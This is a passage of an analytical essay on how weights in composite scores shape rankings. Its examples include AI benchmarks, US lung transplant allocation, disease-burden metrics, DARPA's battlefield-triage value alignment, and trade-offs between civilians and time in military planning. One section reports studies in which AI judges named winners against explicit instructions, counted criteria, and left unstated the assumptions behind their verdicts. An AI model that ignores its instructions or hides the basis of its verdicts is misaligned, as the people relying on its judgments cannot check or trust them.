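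Scores on these benchmarks are unusually highly correlated. Two of the six have a correlation of 0.96, and all six together behave like about two separate measures. Removing one of that pair left the overall order nearly the same, but the top model dropped to fourth. With thousands of models, many near the top have close scores, so two rankings can be almost identical and still have different models in first place. Wainer's result therefore gives a buyer only limited reassurance, because it concerns average accuracy over all the options.

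Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how much the ranking of models varies across a benchmark's tasks, which they call diversity, and the most that irrelevant changes could alter the final ranking. For benchmarks that average scores, they made such a change by replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This keeps the models in the same order on that task but narrows the gaps between their scores, so in an average it has the same effect as lowering the task's weight.

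| Benchmark | Diversity (0 to 1) | Share of model pairs whose order could change |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% |

Across the seven benchmarks of this kind, diversity and instability had a correlation of 0.96. The study's method searches for the most damaging combination of changes and can almost eliminate a task's effect, so ordinary disagreements about weights would change the ranking less. But even when no task could lose more than half its effect, 13 percent of pairs of models on OpenLLM could change order, and one model could move by 45 percent of the length of the ranking.

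Zhang and Hardt point out that a benchmark could be perfectly stable if it consisted of the same question repeated a hundred times. A ranking that stays the same under every change of weights may therefore show that one model is better at nearly everything, like the leading system in EmbodiedGovBench, or only that the tests all measure the same thing.

Developers who vary their own weights usually report that the ranking holds. *StoreBench* (2026) tests AI agents at running an online shop. Under three sets of weights, the top four models and the last stayed in place, and only two in the middle swapped. *CogArena* (2026), which tests agents on behavioural experiments, produced the same ranking under four sets of weights. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how models change their manner in response to a prompt, the same four models led under every rule tried, but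 the paper calls the order within the top three "an artefact of the weights".

Most of these checks use a few weightings chosen by the people who built the score, so they can miss large changes in the ranking. In *Token Arena* (2026), which ranks services that run AI models, moving any weight by ten percentage points left every leader in place. But removing price left only four of the original top ten in the top ten, and removing quality left five. Small adjustments test whether the developers gave their chosen criteria the right weights, but someone who thinks a criterion is irrelevant, or that the score omits an essential one, wants a much larger change.

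Taking safety into account can change a ranking. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares a ranking of models based on which medical answers people preferred with one in which clinicians' ratings of harm and accuracy could override those preferences. The order changed materially. The paper warns that the adjusted ranking isn't a definitive safety ranking either, since the mix of tasks may account for some of the changes.

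### What Arrow's theorem does and doesn't imply

People sometimes cite Arrow's impossibility theorem as proof that no fair overall ranking exists. The theorem concerns rules that use only the order of the options on each criterion. With at least two criteria and three options, no such rule can always produce a consistent overall ranking and also meet these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of orders.
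- If every criterion puts one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how each criterion orders those two.
- No single criterion always decides the result.

Each rule based on ranks has a drawback. Averaging ranks, as in the Army's decision matrix, breaks the third condition, which is why a throwaway plan could change the winner. Strict priority breaks the fourth, because the first criterion always decides unless options tie on it. Letting the majority of criteria decide each pair can produce a cycle.

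Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found such cycles in real results. On one logic test, judged on accuracy, speed and brevity, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three criteria, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They found at least one cycle in 51 of 57 subjects, though they searched many combinations of models and criteria to find them. When they averaged ranks instead, adding one model changed the order of two others in 44 subjects.

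Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a weighted sum on fixed scales, because the sum uses the size of the differences as well as the order. Plans A and B keep their scores whatever other plans are listed, no single criterion always decides the ranking, and a plan that is better on every criterion always scores higher. But somebody must set the trade-off rates between criteria, which Arrow's framework leaves out. With local scales, the scores of A and B do depend on which other plans are listed.

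Rules based on ranks may still work in practice, because the theorem requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, and real criteria don't produce them all. Gordienko and colleagues tested for one pattern that rules out cycles, in which the models can be arranged in a line so that each criterion ranks one model highest and the others lower the farther they are from it on either side. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and criteria, the pattern held in all 57 subjects. Majority comparisons would give a consistent ranking in those cases, though it would still ignore the size of the differences.

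### Rankings without any weights

A user can give a language model a list of criteria without weights and ask which option is best. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, argue that a verdict follows from such a list only if every permitted set of weights favours the same option. By the same test, two plans can be ranked only if every trade-off rate a commander accepts puts them in the same order. For a weighted sum, software can apply the test by finding the smallest and largest lead one option can have over another across the permitted weights.

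Pan and colleagues tested whether AI judges stay within that limit. They told six models which of two answers was better on each of five criteria, and instructed them not to name a winner if each answer was better on at least one. The instructions also banned weighting or counting the criteria. Running without step-by-step reasoning, the models handled every clear case correctly, but named a winner in 9 to 81 percent of 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases, a model kept its choice when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and every time it had picked the answer that was better on more criteria.

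With reasoning on, the models tested broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't supply a missing trade-off rate. When the researchers left the trade-offs open and showed GPT-6.1-sol the answers, it failed to state the assumption behind its verdict in 29.8 percent of 400 conflicts. A judge that decided by counting criteria would choose Plan A over Plan B by two to one, however many people Plan A was expected to kill.

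## Why weights go unrevised and how they can be kept under review

Knowing how much a weight must change to alter a ranking is of little use unless someone is prepared to change it. Several organisations have revised the weights in their composite scores and explained why, so the common criticism that nobody ever revisits them is not literally true. But they mostly did so years after the first complaints, or after something had gone wrong.

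There is little direct evidence on how often weights are revised, and nobody appears to have measured it across a large sample of composite scores. Individual cases are skewed towards revision, because organisations usually announce changes to their weights but have nothing to announce when they leave them alone. Outsiders can seldom tell whether the weights in military software have been revised.

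From 2005 to 2023, the United States ranked people waiting for a lung by a score that gave the risk of dying without a transplant twice the weight of survival afterwards. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules for sharing donor organs, updated the score's statistical models during those years but did not change the two-to-one weighting. When it asked people for their views in 2020, the chair of its lung committee observed that none of the groups taking part supported that ratio, according to minutes from OPTN (2020).

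### Why weights stay where they are

Changing a weight means new scores can't be compared directly with old ones. If a staff gives speed less weight this year, its scores may fall because the formula changed rather than because its plans got worse. The staff can avoid this problem by recalculating the old scores with the new weight, but only if someone kept the separate measurements used to produce them.

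Changing a weight also takes work. When OPTN raised a single weight, it updated every candidate's score, scaled down the extra points that reviewers had granted to some candidates, and told hospitals to revise their training and patient materials, according to its *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*. A military that wanted to change a weight in commercial software might also need a new contract and another round of testing. Even a good revision can make things worse at first. At a November 2025 meeting of the lung committee, a member noted that compliance with the rules had dipped temporarily whenever the policy on any organ changed (OPTN, 2025).

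Weights probably also go unrevised because nobody is responsible for them, though this is harder to document. A vendor's engineers may choose the default weights, a procurement office may accept the software, and staff may use it every day, each assuming that the weights are someone else's job. A standing committee that meets regularly is responsible for the lung score, and the network has revised the score more than once in three years, which fits this explanation but is only one case.

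People also have no reason to revise a number they take for a measurement. The nurse managers Reed and Jones describe, who treated a red or green display as certain, were unlikely to ask who had chosen its settings. Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024), in *Decisional value scores*, call many ethical metrics mere "proxies" for values that are richer and harder to measure, and warn that users who forget this can cause further ethical problems.

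Some weights go unrevised because nobody knows they exist, and a committee can't debate whether a weight is too high until someone calculates it. The old lung allocation rules had no number for how much distance should count against need. They offered lungs first to candidates within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital, so a candidate 248 miles away came before one with a higher score at 252. The network's contractor, UNOS, analysed thousands of past allocations to find the weights implied by such rules. Placement efficiency, which mainly rewards being close to the donor, had a weight of 81 percent, according to OPTN (2020).

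### Dropping the age weights from life-years

The Global Burden of Disease study compares diseases by the healthy years they cost, in a unit called the disability-adjusted life year. In the version of the 1990s, a year of life at age x counted as

0.1658 · x · e^(−0.04x)

years. The formula peaks at age 25, when a year counts as 1.52. At age 5 it counts as 0.68 and at age 70 as 0.71, so one year at 25 offset more than two years of childhood or old age.

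The study's designers argued that young adults support children and old people, and that the weights favoured no group because everyone passes through every age. Critics, including the economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson in 1997, thought that a measure of ill health should not value a year by the age of the person living it. The designers' second argument is also weak for people who die young, whom the measure is supposed to count, because a child who dies at five never reaches the favoured ages.

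After consulting philosophers and economists, the study's leaders dropped the age weights and the 3 percent annual discount on future years from the 2010 edition, published in 2012. The years of life counted as lost to a death in infancy rose from about 33 to 86, although part of the increase came from a longer standard life expectancy. The researchers recalculated the 1990 figures by the same method, so the trends stayed comparable.

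The age weights were revised because of an ethical argument, about fifteen years after Anand and Hanson published theirs. No new data had shown the weights to be wrong, and no data could have. Counting every year equally is also a value judgment, but one that most users can see and state.

### Putting the lung weights to the public

Between August and October 2020, OPTN invited the public to compare six criteria in pairs, using the analytic hierarchy process. Nearly 200 people took part, of whom 44 percent were transplant professionals from hospitals and 31 percent were patients. Only about ten of the 57 patients were waiting for a transplant or had a relative who was, and many came from the Washington area because a committee member there had encouraged them. Staff responded to concerns about the sample by saying that having informed participants mattered more than having a large number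 of them.

The public gave placement efficiency a weight of 10 percent, and the committee gave it 9 percent. Staff then converted the weights into "exchange rates", meaning how much of one factor, in its own units, offsets a given change in another.

| What is traded | Old policy | Committee's weights | Public's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nautical miles offset by one day less of expected survival without a transplant | 1.2 | 47 | 27.2 |
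| Nautical miles offset by one day more of expected survival after a transplant | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.5 |
| Days of survival after a transplant offset by one day less without one | 2 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

The distance scale is not linear, so the rates in miles under the new weights apply only to longer journeys, where the lungs travel by air.

One committee member found the distance rates "unsettling" and said that including numbers in the original questions would have changed the answers. This fits research on importance ratings, because the participants had compared criteria without knowing what range each covered. Staff had considered asking people to choose between detailed scenarios instead, but thought this method worked less well with patients, some of whom felt they were playing God even when making the simple comparisons.

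The committee didn't adopt the survey's weights directly. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues first simulated six sets of weights on the patients waiting in 2018 and 2019 (*Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, 2022). In the simulation, 435 patients died waiting under the old rules. The table gives the number of these deaths under each set of weights.

| Weight on placement efficiency | Survival before and after transplant weighted equally | Survival before transplant weighted double |
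|---|---|---|
| 10% | 260 | 231 |
| 15% | 269 | 236 |
| 20% | 280 | 247 |

In March 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network adopted a set of weights with an estimated 260 deaths, although another set had 29 fewer. The adopted set gave more lungs to the people expected to live longest with them. Someone might reasonably reject that trade-off, but the network had an estimate of the additional deaths when it chose, and very few builders of composite scores have ever had a comparable estimate for their own weights.

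According to OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent*, removals from the waiting list because of death or severe illness fell from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years in the first year under the new score (a patient-year is one patient waiting for one year). The median distance between donor and recipient hospitals doubled, from 192 to 385 nautical miles. ATS's *Waitlist Deaths Dropped Under New Lung Transplant Allocation System* (2025) summarises a separate study, in which 4.1 percent of patients died or left the list under the new score, down from 8.4 percent under the rules in force after 2017. These figures compare one period with another, so other changes in care may explain part of the improvement.

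### Two revisions and a quarrel

The simulations had predicted that patients with blood type O, who can accept lungs only from type O donors, would get transplants considerably faster, but their share of transplants fell in the first three months. OPTN (2023) found that more type O lungs were going to patients with other blood types and that type O patients were waiting longer. The network said it had detected the problem through routine monitoring, and it approved new points for blood type that September, as Medical Xpress (2024) reported. The transplant rate for type O patients then rose from 218 to 263 per 100 patient-years. This is probably the best evidence that scheduled reviews work, since the network found and corrected a serious error within about six months.

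The next revision was much more contentious. In October 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reported that the organisations placing donor lungs had departed from the ranked list more often since the new score began. They placed about 15 percent of lungs out of order in 2024. This is a problem for any published weight, because if coordinators skip distant patients to save time, closeness counts for more in practice than the 10 percent the policy specifies.

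Officials favoured giving closeness more weight, so that the top of the list would contain fewer distant hospitals. The lung committee was not convinced, because departures from the list had been falling for two months with the weights unchanged. One member also calculated that, given the time limits for replies, going through the first twenty candidates would take at least eleven hours wherever their hospitals were. Twelve members voted to leave the weights alone and continue monitoring. When the vice chair asked for a fallback in case the board insisted on acting, nine chose a weight of 15 percent and three abstained. Three days later the board voted 30 to 2 for 15 percent, as an emergency action that could take effect before public comment (OPTN, 2025).

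| Criterion | Weight in 2023 | Weight after the emergency change |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biological difficulty of matching | 15 | 14.2 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Having donated an organ | 5 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

Because every other weight shrank, the five-point increase means that a difference in placement efficiency can now offset a 59 percent larger difference in any other criterion. Cleveland Clinic's *New Analysis Finds Geographical Differences in Access to Donor Lungs, Transplants* (2026) reports a model of the effect on 3,917 candidates. In the model, 23.9 percent of candidates who had ranked in the top ten for a donor's lungs dropped out of the top ten, and patients who were hard to match, including those with type O blood, were set back more than others.

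Publishing the weights also let readers check critics' claims. One person who commented on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* objected that the board had taken five points from biologically disadvantaged patients. The update's table shows that the criterion for biological disadvantage lost 0.8 points and that the rest of the five came from other criteria. The commenter overstated the change but was right that these patients would lose out.

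### Publishing the rates

Any developer could, as the lung network's staff did in 2020, pick a unit that people understand, such as miles or hours, and calculate how much of it offsets one unit of each other criterion. Where a scale is curved, the developer would give the rate at a few typical points. For Plans A and B, one line of arithmetic shows that one hour saved offsets 1.25 expected deaths, a tradeoff that a commander can accept or reject.

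The rate is easy to calculate, but publishing it can cause problems. An official who admits to using a rate invites outrage from people who would never have noticed the weights. In war, an enemy who knew the rate could also work out how many civilians to keep near a headquarters to make an attack on it score badly. That is a good reason to show the rate only to commanders, legal advisers and a legislative committee with security clearance, but not a reason to avoid calculating it.

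### Fixing weights in advance, with an end date

People who can see which option is winning can adjust the weights until their favourite comes first. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, therefore requires developers to fix weights and acceptance limits before anyone examines the test results. A military staff could do the same by recording its weights before it drafts any plans, as the Army already does with its criteria. But the staff may learn from the plans that a fixed weight was foolish, so it needs a way to change one openly, with the old and new rankings shown side by side.

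A scheduled review can catch mistakes that take longer to appear, but the interval is hard to choose. An HRSA official told the lung committee that solid data on a change would take about two months. A representative of the national transplant registry warned that so few candidates die on the waiting list that a short period might not reveal an increase in deaths. Patients who wait longer may also reach surgery in worse condition, which a count of deaths on the list would miss. A useful review plan would specify in advance what will be measured and what result would reverse the change. The board acted on the lung weights before all its tools for judging the change were ready. When a board member asked in June for organ-by-organ reports to help judge it, staff were still developing them (OPTN, 2026).

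The board's emergency resolution did contain one good safeguard. The 15 percent weight lapses twelve months after taking effect unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it after public comment. An ordinary review date is easy to miss because the weights stay in force if nobody acts, whereas an automatic lapse forces those who want to keep the new weight to defend it. Military software would need a safe set of weights to fall back on, since weights that expired during an operation could leave a staff with no ranking.

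### Letting users choose

A developer can also let users set the weights. Dynaboard, a platform for comparing language models that Facebook researchers and colleagues introduced in 2021, let visitors adjust the weights on accuracy, speed, memory use, robustness and fairness, and re-ranked the models to match. Someone choosing a model for a phone could give memory use much more weight than someone with a data centre.

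Visitors controlled only part of each trade-off rate. Before applying their weights, Dynaboard converted the other measures into units of accuracy, at rates it estimated from the models on the leaderboard. If those models typically used two more gigabytes of memory for each extra point of accuracy, then at equal weights two gigabytes offset one point. Adding a few unusual models could change that rate even if no visitor changed a weight. The rates also described how existing models differed, which indicates little about how much memory a visitor would give up for accuracy.

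User-set weights suit choices that mainly affect the user. They suit strikes much less well, because the people who bear the harm don't set the weights. If each commander set the rate, the same army could give civilians in neighbouring districts different protection, and a commander who wanted Plan A could keep adjusting the rate until that plan scored highest. OPTN found a sensible compromise by giving committee members a tool to change the weights and see how the candidates' rankings changed, then requiring everyone to settle on one set of weights for the whole country.

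### Showing every unbeaten option

Software can avoid weights by removing only the plans for which another plan is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Economists call the remaining plans Pareto-optimal. The user sees all of these plans, with a separate figure for each measure, and chooses one.

Suppose a staff has three plans that differ only in time and expected deaths. A weighted sum would hide the balanced plan, which scores 0.45 on both criteria.

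| Plan | Hours | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 12 |
| Middle | 13 | 7 |
| Slow | 20 | 0 |

None of the three plans is better than another on both time and deaths. The middle plan takes 9 hours longer than the fast one and avoids 5 deaths, or 1.8 hours per death. The slow plan takes another 7 hours and avoids 7 more deaths, or 1 hour per death. If hours are traded against deaths at a constant rate, the middle plan beats the fast one only for someone who would accept a delay of more than 1.8 hours to avoid a death, and that person would also accept 1 hour per death to choose the slow plan. The middle plan therefore can't rank first under any weights, even though a commander who expects enemy reinforcements after 15 hours and won't accept 12 deaths might well want it.

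The method's weakness is that it removes few plans when there are many criteria, since a plan survives unless some rival does at least as well on all of them. If the criteria are unrelated and there are no ties, probability theory gives the average number of survivors among 100 plans.

| Number of criteria | Unbeaten plans out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 94 |

The list is longer still when the criteria conflict, and shorter when they agree. Five plans are a helpful shortlist, but no commander can compare 94 during an operation, and software that sorted them would need another rule with its own value judgments. Dropping criteria would shorten the list, but that means giving them a weight of zero. The method also doesn't settle the final choice. Plans A and B are both unbeaten, so a staff with only those two would still have to choose between them.

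### In the Moment

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has also explored taking values from a particular person whom others already trust. Its In the Moment programme, announced in 2022, concerns triage on the battlefield and after disasters. Experienced medics disagree about whom to treat first in such cases, and there is no set of correct answers for training a machine.

Researchers give a medic a series of hard cases and use the choices to estimate how strongly attributes such as risk aversion and moral desert influence that person. Moral desert here is the tendency to put people who were not to blame for an injury ahead of those who were. Developers then adjust an AI system until its choices have a similar profile. Evaluators measure how closely the two profiles match and test whether people would be more willing to hand decisions to a system that resembles them.

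In a test published in 2024, with 62 triage scenarios and six attributes, researchers at the software company Kitware found that written instructions alone could move language models such as Llama 2 towards or away from an attribute. Collecting several answers, some under the opposite instructions, and combining them as weighted votes improved the match. In work published in 2025, a Kitware team had a model rate each possible response on each attribute, using a few worked examples, and then pick the response closest to a target profile. This version is easier to inspect because a reviewer can see the ratings and the target separately. However, the team tested it on general questions of morals and helpfulness, which are very different from decisions in a field hospital.

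These results show that developers can steer a model towards a profile, but not that the profile deserves to be followed. Two respected medics may differ sharply on moral desert, and a wounded driver who caused the crash would then have a better chance under one medic's profile than under the other's. A system that copied a medic's preference for blameless patients, or for patients from the medic's own side, could also break the law, because under the First Geneva Convention only urgent medical reasons justify treating one wounded soldier before another. A measured profile would need hard limits set by someone other than the medic.

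DARPA's approach also makes a medic's values easy to copy. A profile installed in thousands of devices would affect far more patients than one medic treats, and it would stay the same after the medic had learned from experience and changed. It would need a review date as much as any set of weights does.

### Who should set the weights

The dispute over lungs was about authority as well as evidence. The specialists and patient representatives on the committee opposed the new weight, the federal agency wanted action, and the board had the power to decide. In *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026), the Lung Transplant Foundation complains that the board acted without first seeking public comment and overrode its own experts. The professional society ISHLT (2026) also strongly opposed the change and the way the board had adopted it. The board's defenders can reply that the committee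 is responsible mainly for lung patients, while the board is responsible for the whole system, including whether anyone follows the list.

A commander has a strong claim to set military weights, because she is responsible for the attack and knows how much an hour matters that day. But she also has reasons to favour her own troops and mission. Experts can estimate consequences better than she can, but they are unelected, and those who specialise in proportionality disagree widely about how many deaths are acceptable.

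Legislators have a mandate from voters, and they can set rules before a war begins, when nobody knows which plan the rules will favour. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, write that American senators are taking steps to restrict how the Department of Defense develops and uses AI, though important gaps in civilian protection remain. But the civilians most at risk usually live in another country and can't vote for those senators. A legislature might therefore value their lives too little, and its voters might approve.

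The people at risk have the least influence over the weights. Few participants in the lung exercise were waiting for an organ, even though it made some effort to include patients. Patients also have conflicting interests, since a rule that helps someone near a donor hospital can hurt someone far away. Civilians in a war zone would be much harder to consult, and they could reasonably refuse to give any weight to the attacker's convenience. Survivors of earlier strikes and groups that record civilian harm could still represent some of these civilians' interests by pointing out missing criteria, challenging casualty estimates and demanding a review when the estimates prove too low.

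No single group has a convincing claim to the whole job, so it seems better to divide it. A legislature, or a ministry that answers to it, could decide which criteria every score must include and limit how many expected deaths one hour may offset. Experts would supply the estimates and work out the rates. Commanders could use any rate up to the ceiling, and groups representing civilians could trigger a review. If the ceiling were 0.5 deaths per hour, and a percentage point of success offset half a death, a commander who chose 0.5 would get Plan A, and one who chose 0.3 would get Plan B.

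That leaves discretion to the person responsible for the operation, but as with the casualty cutoffs, commanders might come to treat 0.5 as the normal rate because it is permitted. A ministry could watch for this by recording the rate used in each decision and asking for reasons when most rates are at the ceiling.
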